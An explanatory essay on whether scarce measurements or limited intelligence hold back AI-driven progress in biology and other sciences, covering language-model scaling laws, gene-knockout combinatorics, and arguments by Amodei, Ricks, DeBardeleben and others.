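# Data scarcity as a limit on AI in biology, physics and other sciences

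## What it means for data to limit a scientific problem

A scientific problem is data-limited when new or better measurements would speed progress more than better reasoning about existing ones. Many people expect more capable AI systems to solve long-standing problems such as cancer and controlled nuclear fusion, because greater intelligence might succeed where human researchers have not. Intelligence here means the ability of a person or an AI system to reason, model, plan and design experiments. Others reply that these problems are data-limited, because researchers lack measurements more than they lack ideas. On this view, the systems being studied are noisy, poorly understood or chaotic, and more computing power cannot extract from a dataset what nobody measured.

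Data limits a scientific problem when more data would advance the work further than better analysis would. Almost all problems have some data and would benefit from better analysis, so the question is which would help more at the time. The answer can change. A new instrument may give researchers more data than they can analyse, and a few years later they may have learned all they can from it.

### Text and measurements

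The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to progress in AI: computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and data. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have had plenty of data. They learn by predicting the next token, a piece of text averaging about 0.8 English words, across a very large collection of writing. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, while the largest training sets of the time used around 10 trillion. People had written this text for their own purposes, and developers only had to collect and filter it. But the supply is finite, and on the trends of the time, Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to reach the size of the whole usable stock between 2026 and 2032.

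Besides being plentiful, text has the advantage that much of it shows how somebody reasoned, as in a proof, a legal argument or a programmer's account of how she found a bug. Training a model to predict the next line of a proof is close to training it in the reasoning itself.

Scientific data seldom come free in this way. Somebody has to produce them with an instrument, often one measurement at a time. Finding a protein's structure, for example, requires specialised equipment such as a cryo-electron microscope, and using clinical records usually requires an ethical review first. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) gives both as reasons why experimental data stay scarce. Ambrose Carr writes in *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery* that "we don't have an internet's worth of data in biology". Carr heads data science at Biohub, a research organisation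 that builds datasets and AI models of cells, and he thinks measuring everything in every cell and tissue is probably beyond current technology.

The scientific literature also cannot replace the measurements behind it. Papers tend to report averages without the spread of individual results, and scientists seldom write up failed experiments. According to the survey, a statistically significant result can make journals as much as three times more likely to publish a study. A model trained on papers therefore learns scientists' conclusions but little about the observations behind them.

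Measured in bytes, though, biology has plenty of data. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) puts the raw sequence data in one public archive at more than 50 petabytes. All the plain text on the indexed web comes to about 2 petabytes, assuming four bytes per token, as Villalobos and colleagues do. The archive is about 25 times larger, but cell biology remains hard to predict. A DNA sequence alone does not show how the cell it came from will respond to a drug.

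How much data a problem requires also depends on whether its rules are known. Programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level could improve without further data because people know the rules of those games completely, and a computer can generate as many games as needed. The National Academies point out that the underlying rules of the biology in question are generally unknown, so biological AI will probably keep depending on large datasets. Physics varies, since researchers often know the equations but lack something else.

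### Five ways in which data can fall short

"Not enough data" covers several different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

The plainest way data can limit a scientific problem is by having too few samples, where a sample is one measured case, such as one patient, one cell or one run of a machine. Rare diseases are the standard example. A hospital can buy more scanners, but it can't increase the number of patients with a condition that only a few hundred people have.

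Noise is variation in a measurement that does not come from the quantity one wants to know. Two blood-pressure readings from the same patient, five minutes apart, will differ because the patient has moved, or talked, or because the cuff sits a little differently. Averaging helps here, at a known rate. Suppose that each reading carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n readings has variance nσ². The average is that sum divided by n, which gives it a variance of σ²/n and a typical error of

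σ/√n.

If one reading is typically off by 10 units, the average of four is off by about 5, the average of a hundred by about 1, and the average of ten thousand by about 0.1. Each further decimal place costs a hundred times as many readings. (In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, even a small error that survives the averaging grows with time.)

Missing variables are a different matter. Imagine a health survey in which coffee drinkers turn out to have more lung cancer than other people, because more of them smoke, and imagine that nobody asked about smoking. Smoking is then a confounder: an unmeasured or uncontrolled factor that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. The difference that the survey finds is the sum of three parts:

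observed difference = true effect of coffee + contribution of smoking + random error

A larger study reduces only the random error. If coffee does nothing and smoking accounts for three extra cases per thousand, the estimated effect of coffee will be roughly three per thousand in a study of ten thousand people and very close to three in a study of ten million. The second estimate is just as wrong, but its narrow margin of error makes it look more trustworthy. Laboratory data can have the same problem. If one laboratory prepared all the diseased tissue and another all the healthy tissue, a model may learn to tell the laboratories apart. Detecting this requires a record of who prepared what, but according to the survey, datasets often omit experimental conditions and calibration details, or encode them inconsistently.

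Data can also limit a problem by lacking interventions, which are deliberate changes made to a system to see what follows. Cell biologists call them perturbations. Suppose a gene is unusually active in tumour cells. This activity may be a cause of the tumour or a result of it, and a million more snapshots of tumour cells might not show which. Switching the gene off in some cells and watching them would give much stronger evidence. For this reason, Carr wants large datasets from experiments that perturb each gene in each type of cell.

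Finally, the data may contain no samples from the conditions of interest. Medical datasets come mostly from well-funded institutions in rich countries, so a model trained on them may do badly in a rural clinic elsewhere. Statisticians call this difference between the training cases and the cases of interest a distribution shift. In materials science, datasets lean towards computer-generated structures, and chemists rarely record failed syntheses, so a model has little evidence for predicting which recipes will not work.

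More data of the same kind will fix a shortage of samples and reduce the effect of noise. It does little for the other three, which need a measurement that nobody has made yet. This is one reason arguments over whether a field "has enough data" so often go unresolved.

### A formula for the value of more data

For language models researchers have gone further and fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, for how a model's error falls as its size, its training data or its compute grows. The best known comes from a team at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their results with

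L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training data. Both terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would still remain because the next word in a text can't always be predicted from the words before it.

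The team's constants for text were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with one billion parameters trained on one billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.35 and the data penalty is 1.24, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 1.24, or about 3.28. Making the model infinitely large would remove the size penalty but lower the loss only to 2.93. At the original model size, a little over three times the data would be enough to reach 2.93, and ten times the data would lower the loss to about 2.69. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, 2.93 to about 19, and 2.69 to about 15.

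When noise is averaged away, the error falls with an exponent of one half, so halving it takes four times as many readings. The data penalty has a smaller exponent, b = 0.28, so halving it takes about twelve times as much text.

These constants have since been disputed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, and fitted the formula again. (Chinchilla was the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their conclusions, and the formula has taken its name.) The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.35, B = 2,085 and b = 0.37. They traced the discrepancy partly to rounding in the printed exponents and partly to fitting software that had stopped too early, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained why the original margin of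 error was about fifty times too narrow. Such margins shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so one that small would have required some 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the same formula to results from another collection of web text and found a third, different set of constants. The table shows the example calculated with all three sets.

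| Loss predicted for | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Muennighoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion parameters, one billion tokens | 3.28 | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| Ten times the parameters, same data | 3.09 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Infinitely many parameters, same data | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Same model, ten times the data | 2.69 | 2.63 | 2.66 |

The pattern still holds with the changed constants, and so does the 2022 paper's main practical advice, that developers should enlarge models and datasets in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to the fit in several ways and found that the advice held despite sizable errors. The formula is weaker for forecasting. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*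 (2026) tested it, it did worse the further the researchers extrapolated from small training runs to large ones.

The worked example also starts with very little text for the model's size, at one token per parameter rather than the recommended 20. If the model were trained on 20 billion tokens instead, the loss with the 2022 constants would be about 2.58. Making the model infinitely large would lower the loss to 2.23, while using ten times the data would lower it only to 2.33. Under the same formula and constants, enlarging the model can now help more than adding ten times the data. Whether data are the limit therefore depends on the starting point, and an advocate of either side can choose one that supports their case.

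Only one of the five shortages appears in the formula as D. Noise in the quantity to be predicted and variables that nobody recorded both raise E, the part that neither a larger model nor more examples can reduce. But E is fixed only for a given kind of input and target, so measuring something new about each case may lower it. Missing interventions and unsampled conditions do not appear in the formula at all, because researchers test the model on new examples from the same source as its training data. A model can score well on such a test and still be wrong about what a drug would do. Whether models of cells follow this kind of curve at all is a separate empirical question.

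### What a better algorithm can change

The loss of 2.93 is the limit for an infinitely large model, calculated from constants that describe one way of training models in 2022. Model size is not the same as intelligence, so the figure does not prove that intelligence cannot help. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future methods should try to improve the exponents. A person or an AI system that devised a better method would shift the whole curve without collecting new tokens.

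Several groups have since done this on a small scale. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on compute. When the Stanford team took the usual approach of repeating the data and enlarging the model, the models soon began to memorise their training text, and their loss on new text rose. The team then limited memorisation by penalising large parameter values up to 30 times as strongly as usual. Loss now fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, with some tuning, lowered the estimated floor to 3.27. The team estimated that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match all the improvements combined, even with infinite compute.

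A public contest called Slowrun poses the same problem with 100 million tokens. *q0* (2026), which describes a method for it, starts from a baseline that already matches a set of reference models trained on a billion tokens, ten times as many. Repeating data also helps. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost no loss compared with fresh text, after which the gains from further compute shrink quickly.

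A factor of five or ten matters a great deal when new data arrive slowly, and Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by only about 3 per cent a year, while the compute that developers use for training grows fourfold. However, these results come from web text, the main experiments used at most a few hundred million tokens, and the test text came from the same source as the training text. They show that better methods can substitute for more samples of the same kind, but none of the methods supplies a variable that nobody recorded or the result of an experiment that nobody ran. People who accept the formula and all of the arithmetic above therefore still disagree about what holds science back.

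One position is that a lack of measurements is the limit, because the most important systems are too noisy or too poorly understood for anyone to work out their behaviour from existing data. A second is that intelligence is the limit, because better reasoning would make it possible to learn far more from existing data and to choose much more informative experiments. A third is that clinical testing is the limit, at least in medicine, because even a correct idea for a treatment must be tested in patients for months or years before it can help anyone.

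## The case that measurements are the limit

Several of the people who argue that a lack of measurements holds science back run drug or biotechnology companies, and they usually make the argument in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Some facts about a system do not follow from anything that people have recorded about it.
2. In biology nobody yet knows most of the governing rules, so nobody can calculate the missing facts from theory.
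3. The number of conditions that might matter is too large for anyone to measure them all.
4. Each measurement takes physical time, and some take years.
5. Reasoning alone therefore stalls. Once it has drawn what it can from existing records, progress moves at the pace of new measurements.

Someone can accept all five and still expect AI to be very useful. The argument concerns what sets the pace.

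### What the records leave open

Probability theory gives an exact version of the claim that some facts do not follow from the records. Suppose that two explanations, H1 and H2, compete to account for the same records D. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after someone has taken the records into account:

P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)]

If both explanations make the records equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the records don't change the odds. For example, an overactive gene in tumour cells might look the same in snapshots whether it was a cause of the tumour or a result. If so, better reasoning about the snapshots can't show which it was. Switching the gene off changes the odds, because the two explanations predict different results from doing so.

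A better reasoner still has two ways forward. She may notice that the accounts predict slightly different snapshots, or she may know a theory that makes one account implausible from the start. The second route requires known rules, which biology mostly lacks, according to a 2026 article on AI and cancer in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Meteorologists can describe the atmosphere with equations, but biologists cannot yet list everything the body contains, let alone say what each part does. The article concludes that AI cannot be trained on what has not been measured.

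David Ricks, chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, estimated in a November 2025 podcast that "we might know 10% to 15% of human biology" (quoted in Hudson 2026, *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem*). A few months later he described researchers as "sort of like a toddler in the language of biology" (Angelo 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He granted that machines predict protein structures well, but said this was perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problem that drug discovery involves. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted that cancer and several other diseases could be eliminated in under ten years. Ricks called this attractive but unlikely, citing large gaps in the knowledge of biology and the need for randomised trials in people (IT之家 2026, *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”*).

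The 10 to 15 per cent is an experienced person's guess, since nobody can count the facts of biology that remain to be found. Ignorance also doesn't by itself show that more measurement is needed, because people may not have thought hard enough. Better evidence comes from Lilly's drugs for diabetes and obesity, which Ricks discussed with Thompson (2026) in *Why AI Is 'Not Particularly Good' at Curing Disease*. These drugs imitate gut hormones, such as GLP-1, that signal to the body that it has eaten. Some people who took them also lost their craving for tobacco or alcohol, and Ricks said that "no one would've hypothesized that at the beginning". Lilly is now running studies to confirm the effect.

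Part of the same drugs' history fits the argument less well. Lilly's annual report of April 2007 already featured a diabetes patient whose friends had noticed that she was losing weight. Ricks says the company could not raise the dose then because two injections a day caused nausea and vomiting. He says patients lost more weight once engineers had redesigned the protein to last a week. The weight loss was already on record, but the company lacked a better molecule, which better reasoning might have produced sooner.

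Elizabeth Hudson, a neuroscientist who heads the biological-data company Ambitious Bio, argues that the likely existing sources of the missing facts all fall short. UK Biobank, a British research project, has gathered data on half a million people, but reading that many genomes is far easier than profiling the proteins in their organs. A genetic study can identify a promising protein without showing whether diseased tissue contains it or which healthy organs depend on it. Diagnoses in health records may reflect billing codes more than biology. Drug companies know much about what happens when they interfere with a protein, but they have little reason to catalogue healthy tissue, because no single drug programme would pay for it.

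Some useful records are not public, including those of failed experiments, which are seldom published. Thomas Fuchs, who leads AI at Lilly, considers the literature alone too little to train an artificial scientist on. He told Fierce Biotech, in *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare*, that the company plans to build models on its own decades of research. Hudson accepts that a model with access to every company's archive would learn faster, but thinks it would still lack broad reference data on healthy and diseased tissue. Both Fuchs and Hudson have a commercial interest here, since Lilly's archive is worth more if data are scarce and Hudson's company produces datasets. Najat Khan has less to gain from saying that data are scarce, because she is chief executive of Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which was founded on the promise of AI in drug discovery. In Mint's *The quest to use AI to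 help find new drugs*, she says AI has not yet changed drug development much, partly because of the limited supply of scientific data and the cost of computing.

In *Data Deficits*, the computational biologist Alex Washburne writes that data become the limiting factor in fields that have enough computing power and a satisfactory model design. (He calls this shortage "insufficient or inadequate data" and uses "data deficit" for when a country gives away more valuable data than it receives.) By his account, biology may not fully meet the condition about model design, because he thinks designs made for DNA, which has no spaces between its "words", could probably beat those borrowed from language models.

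### Counting the combinations

If the facts are missing and theory cannot supply them, the obvious answer is to go and measure them. The difficulty is how many there are. Humans have about 20,000 genes, the figure given in Microsoft's *Can AI learn the language of biology to reimagine medicine?*, and a biologist could switch them off one at a time in 20,000 experiments. But genes act together, so she may also want to know what happens when two or three are off at once:

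pairs = 20,000 × 19,999 / 2 ≈ 200 million

triples = 20,000 × 19,999 × 19,998 / 6 ≈ 1.33 trillion

Readings from single cells are noisy, so suppose she measures 100 cells for each condition. Averaging them reduces independent noise tenfold, because that noise falls with the square root of the number of cells. The table compares the number of cells she would need with the 26 million in a dataset called X-Cell.

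| Genes switched off | Conditions | Cells needed | Share of conditions that 26 million cells cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20,000 | 2 million | All, 13 times over |
| Two | 200 million | 20 billion | About 0.13% |
| Three | 1.33 trillion | 133 trillion | About 0.00002% |

These counts are for one cell type, with every gene either on or off. Testing ten cell types, three strengths of each change and four time points would multiply the number of conditions by 120. Better machines will not keep up with this growth. A laboratory that became a thousand times faster could test every pair of genes in one cell type, but only about one in five thousand triples.

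The reply is that most combinations may follow from simpler effects. The effect of switching off genes A and B together is

effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

If switching off A slows a cell's growth by 10 units and switching off B slows it by 20, switching off both will slow it by 30 unless the genes interact. When genes don't interact, the biologist can predict their combined effect from the single-gene experiments, which need only 2 million cells. Genes that do interact may do so in a regular way. If the 20,000 genes fell into 200 groups whose members all behaved alike, the biologist would need to test only about 20,000 combinations of groups, and 2 million cells would again be enough. The 200 million pairs are therefore the most the biologist would have to test.

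The cells determine how far the true number lies below that bound. Some of the exceptions could matter a great deal. If two genes back each other up, a cell survives the loss of either but dies without both. Single-gene experiments would show almost no effect, and adding their results would predict a healthy cell. A drug developer looking for ways to kill tumour cells would want to know about such a pair. She would also need to measure some pairs before she could tell which genes belong in a group. The count shows that nobody can measure everything, but it doesn't establish how many measurements are needed.

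### Measurements that take their own time

Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will get stuck on "questions that require us to generate data that we can't scale". For example, a doctor who wants to know why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug can take a sample, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so she sees those cells at only one moment and cannot watch them evolve. She could watch a tumour culture grow in a dish, but a dish leaves out the rest of the body, including the distant organs to which a tumour sends chemical signals before it spreads.

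Jacob Kimmel faces an extreme form of the problem at NewLimit, a company he co-founded to work on ageing, where the result of most interest is how long an animal lives. He told the same publication that "you're just not going to be able to scale 'lifespan of primate' measurements" in any practical way. Using more animals would make the answer more precise but would not produce it any sooner. Trials of whether a drug prolongs patients' lives have the same difficulty. Kimmel also doubts that robots will soon take over most bench work, because biological experiments require many small decisions about faint signals and no machine yet matches the human hand. But he thinks superintelligence and better hardware together could make autonomous laboratories more realistic. He expects science to depend on both cleverness and "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations of the universe".

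A long wait limits progress only if no quicker measurement can replace it. With a blood test that reliably predicted lifespan, Kimmel would get his answer in weeks. But somebody would first have to check the test against real lifespans, which would take as long as measuring lifespans does now.

### If reasoning cost nothing

A common objection is that this case underrates future AI. In response, Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States supposes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at almost every scientific task that can be done through a computer. Machines survey the literature, propose hypotheses, write the software, run the simulations and analyse the results. He sets aside whether or when this will happen and asks what would then hold science back.

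He answers that four things would stay scarce. Someone would have to select which of millions of plausible hypotheses are worth testing. The experiments would need physical access to the world, which is limited by things like accelerator beam time and telescope nights. Someone would have to validate the results by judging which claims the evidence supports. And an institution would have to decide whether to act on those claims, and take responsibility for the decision. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion" because reasoning, which is scarce today, would become plentiful compared with the evidence needed to test it.

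He gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations narrow them to forty. The programme can afford to make six, and the instrument's schedule has room for two. Before anyone can call either material a success, people must link the measurements to calibration records and each specimen's history.

DeBardeleben uses mathematics as a contrast, because there the checking can also be done by computer. One example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks how many points a network can have if each point has a limited number of links and any point can be reached from any other in a limited number of steps. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 versions of the problem, and a program can check a new entry exactly. Between January and 7 October 2026, mathematicians replaced records in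 the table 192 times, in 80 of the 126 versions. DeBardeleben notes that the table's older history is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the burst. AI's role is clearer in his other main example. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unpublished model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, while the others may contain errors. Checking and absorbing results is therefore becoming the slow part even in mathematics, although mathematicians do not have to wait for specimens to grow.

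DeBardeleben also raises an objection to his own argument. Selection and validation both involve reasoning, so an AI as capable as the one he imagines should make them easy too. He accepts that it would improve both, but says a limit remains where a task needs something that inference cannot provide. "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model," he writes, and authority has to come from an institution.

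That answer is correct, but it isn't enough to support the data argument. DeBardeleben's claim is about relative scarcity, and a laboratory can progress quickly even while one resource is scarcer than the rest. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for reasoning and six for measurements. If reasoning became instantaneous, the project would take six months and run about 1.7 times as fast. Now suppose the AI also chose its experiments so well that a tenth of the measurements were enough. If measuring time fell in proportion, the project would take about 18 days and run nearly 17 times as fast. Measurement would be the only limit in both cases. The dispute with those who think intelligence is the limit is therefore largely about how many measurements good reasoning can save. In the search for a material, reasoning had already removed 9,960 of the ten thousand candidates before anyone made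 a specimen.

DeBardeleben cites an experiment that gives a little direct evidence on whether reasoning stalls without new observations. Pal and colleagues let an AI system build a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system further from its starting point, although it continued to find new connections between concepts. The experiment involved only one system, and a better one might have moved further.

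### What would prove it wrong

The data argument could be used to explain any outcome after the fact. When AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, succeeded, Hudson could say that biologists had already measured enough structures. If an AI system cured a cancer next year, someone could say the same about cancer. For the argument to be refutable, its supporters have to name in advance a problem that existing data cannot solve. Hudson names one: finding new proteins that drive a disease and that healthy tissue can do without.

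A fair test would give an AI system only the data collected by a certain date and let it reason about them for as long as its makers liked. The system would then predict the results of experiments unlike any in the data, such as switching off pairs of genes in a type of cell that nobody had yet disturbed. Laboratories would run each experiment twice, because two runs of the same experiment never agree perfectly. If the predictions matched the results as closely as the two runs matched each other, researchers would have learned little from the experiments that they could not have learned from the predictions. The test should include many pairs of genes whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, since the other pairs are easy to predict. Success on one problem might only mean that its data had been sufficient, but repeated success on problems that supporters of the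 argument had chosen as impossible would refute the claim that reasoning stalls without new measurements.

Mint reports that Recursion's AI helped to identify a protein behind an inherited disorder that causes bowel polyps, and that a drug aimed at that protein reduced polyps in a small early trial. This is Recursion's best-known result so far, but it would not count against the view that progress comes from new measurements. Recursion was built on training AI with images of cells, so the result fits that view at least as well as the rival one.

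New measurements would also weaken the argument if they did not improve predictions. *On Using Large Language Models to Understand the Language of Life* (2026) proposes that decoding on a large scale what human genes and their products do would make predictive models of human biology possible. If laboratories did this work and predictions barely improved, supporters could say once or twice that the data were the wrong kind, but each further failure would make a shortage of ideas a more likely explanation.

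## The case that intelligence is the limit

Someone who thinks intelligence is the limit can still agree that biology lacks data. On this view, the data are missing largely because nobody has thought of a good way to collect them. A better biologist would invent a sharper microscope, or settle with one experiment a question that would take her colleagues ten.

The best-known statement of this view is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei draws on his years in biology, when he measured proteins and built probes to record from neurons. He supposes that "powerful AI" already exists and asks what would happen over the next five to ten years. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and control laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would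 run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that such a system would solve everything within days and the idea that a shortage of real-world data would leave it with almost nothing to add.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with the other inputs unchanged, its marginal return. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He names five factors that limit intelligence or that it needs alongside it:

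- The "speed of the outside world". Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The "need for data". Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- "Intrinsic complexity". Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- "Constraints from humans", such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
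- "Physical laws", such as the speed of light or the minimum energy that a computation needs.

These factors reduce the return, as in the earlier example of a ten-month project with four months of reasoning and six of measurement. If an AI system reasons k times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 4/k + 6 months.

| Speed of reasoning | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
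| Human speed | 10 months | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 1.25 |
| 10 times as fast | 6.4 months | 1.56 |
| 100 times as fast | 6.04 months | 1.66 |

If a project takes ten months and six of them go to measuring, doubling the speed of the remaining work saves two months. Going from 10 times the speed to 100 times saves only about 11 days. To finish the whole project in one month, ten times as fast, researchers would need to cut the measuring from six months to less than one. Amodei expects intelligence to shorten the measuring too.

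### AI as a biologist

The AI Amodei has in mind would do nearly everything a biologist does. It would design experiments and run them, either through robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new methods, one of which might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. Many biologists doubt his argument, and he says their usual reason is that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve their quality. He considers this the most common misunderstanding of his position.

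Better reasoning may be the quickest way to get new measurements. A field that lacks data this year could therefore be limited over the next twenty years by a shortage of people who can invent ways to collect it.

Amodei thinks inventors matter most. By his estimate biologists make about one major discovery a year, and these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most of his examples are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely:

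- CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that biologists adapted from a defence bacteria use against viruses
- advanced microscopes
- genome sequencing
- optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it
- CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogramme them to attack a cancer

Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said that scientific progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". A supporter of the data argument could quote the same remark, since Brenner put ideas last, but Amodei would presumably answer that somebody has to think of the new techniques.

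His central claim is that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could be made at least ten times as fast as they are now. He supports it with three observations about past discoveries.

### Do past discoveries show a shortage of ability?

Amodei observes that a tiny number of researchers make the major discoveries, and often the same people more than once. He takes this as a sign of skill, because luck would spread success more widely. But the tiny number is weak evidence of skill, because with one major discovery a year and a few people behind each, the discoverers will be a very small share of biologists whatever the reason for their success.

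Repeat discoveries by the same laboratory are more informative. If 50 discoveries fell at random among 10,000 equally placed laboratories, the chance that at least one laboratory made two or more would be about one in nine, so frequent repeats would rule out this kind of luck. But if only 100 laboratories had the money, equipment and students to make such discoveries, about nine of them would make two or more by luck alone. A first success also attracts money and good students, which make a second one easier. Amodei names no repeat discoverers, so a reader of the essay cannot check whether ability or resources explain their record.

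He also argues that biologists could have made many discoveries years earlier. They had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, and took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This delay is only weak evidence of a shortage of ideas, because part of it came from missing measurements. In the 1980s, biologists had only noticed some oddly repeated DNA sequences. They first showed by experiment that the sequences belonged to an immune system in 2007, and they still had to learn which proteins cut the DNA and how to aim them. Better reasoning might have prompted those experiments sooner.

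The delay looks worse in hindsight than it was. Biologists have noticed many odd things in microbes that never became tools, and a brilliant researcher in 1990 would have had to pick out CRISPR from among them. But lists of past successes also have a bias in the other direction, because they leave out discoveries that somebody could make today from published facts but nobody has made. Amodei thinks there are hundreds of such discoveries.

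Some of the delays he mentions had another cause. The inventor of mRNA vaccines, for example, had the idea early, but other scientists would not support it. More people with ideas would not have solved that problem, but people who were better at judging ideas might have.

Amodei's last observation is that successful projects were often small, or were afterthoughts that few people believed in, and he concludes that discovery takes ingenuity as well as massive resources. But he counts only the projects that worked, so survivorship bias is a serious problem. If 950 small projects and 50 large ones produced ten major discoveries, eight of them from small projects, a large project would still be nearly five times as likely to make one (4 per cent against 0.84 per cent). But if each large project cost 100 times as much as a small one, small projects would produce about 21 times as many discoveries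 for the same money. Nobody can tell which figure matters without knowing the costs and the failures. A small project may also depend on instruments and databases that others paid for, so a low budget doesn't mean that it needed little data.

The three observations make it likely that ability matters, which few people would deny, but they do not support a particular figure such as ten. A better test would cover every project biologists began in a given year, including failures, and record what was already known and what each team still had to measure.

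### Fifty to a hundred years in five to ten

Amodei's forecast assumes that powerful AI will increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold, a figure he describes as a guess. If biologists now make one such discovery a year, they would make 50 to 100 in the next five to ten years, which would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". In biology, he expects it to include the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

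The arithmetic also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up equally. Suppose that major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and the other half continues at its present pace:

overall speed = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times

Fifty to a hundred years of progress would then take about 9 to 18 years. Amodei would expect it to go faster, because he puts the share at more than half and believes that most other progress follows from the major discoveries. But that other progress takes time, and he notes that CRISPR has needed constant improvement to make it safe enough for patients. If AI discovered a comparable technique in the ninth year, the technique would probably have cured few people by the tenth.

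He doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year, because researchers must repeat some experiments several times and each round has a minimum length. The shortest time for a discovery is roughly

number of rounds × time per round

If a treatment needs eight rounds of mouse experiments and each lasts six months, developing it will take four years. A thousand laboratories could develop a thousand such treatments in those four years, but they could not finish even one in a year. This explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, even though the average rate would be no higher.

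Working in parallel speeds up research only if the discoveries do not depend on one another. Amodei believes that many, perhaps most, are independent, but one of his examples, CRISPR, depended on another, DNA sequencing, because biologists had to be able to sequence DNA before they could notice CRISPR. Twenty discoveries that each took a year and depended on the one before would take twenty years, however many laboratories worked on them.

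### Too much conceded, or too little

Amodei accepts much of the argument that data is the limit. He writes that "sometimes raw data is lacking and in its absence more intelligence does not help," and he doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, he thinks the quality of data is a bigger problem than the quantity. Researchers seldom have data that separates the effect they care about from the "10,000 confounding things" happening around it. His own protein measurements were plentiful but noisy, and they did not show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it was.

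Amodei makes a similar concession about ageing. Even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then, because they would have to wait to see how long people lived. He guesses that the most important need is a reliable test of how fast a person is ageing. Such a test would also mean that Jacob Kimmel's company didn't have to wait for primates to live out their lifespans. Amodei and the supporters of the data argument therefore largely agree about what is missing, but disagree about how quickly a very capable AI could supply it or find a way to do without it.

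The economist Tyler Cowen raises a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), writing that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

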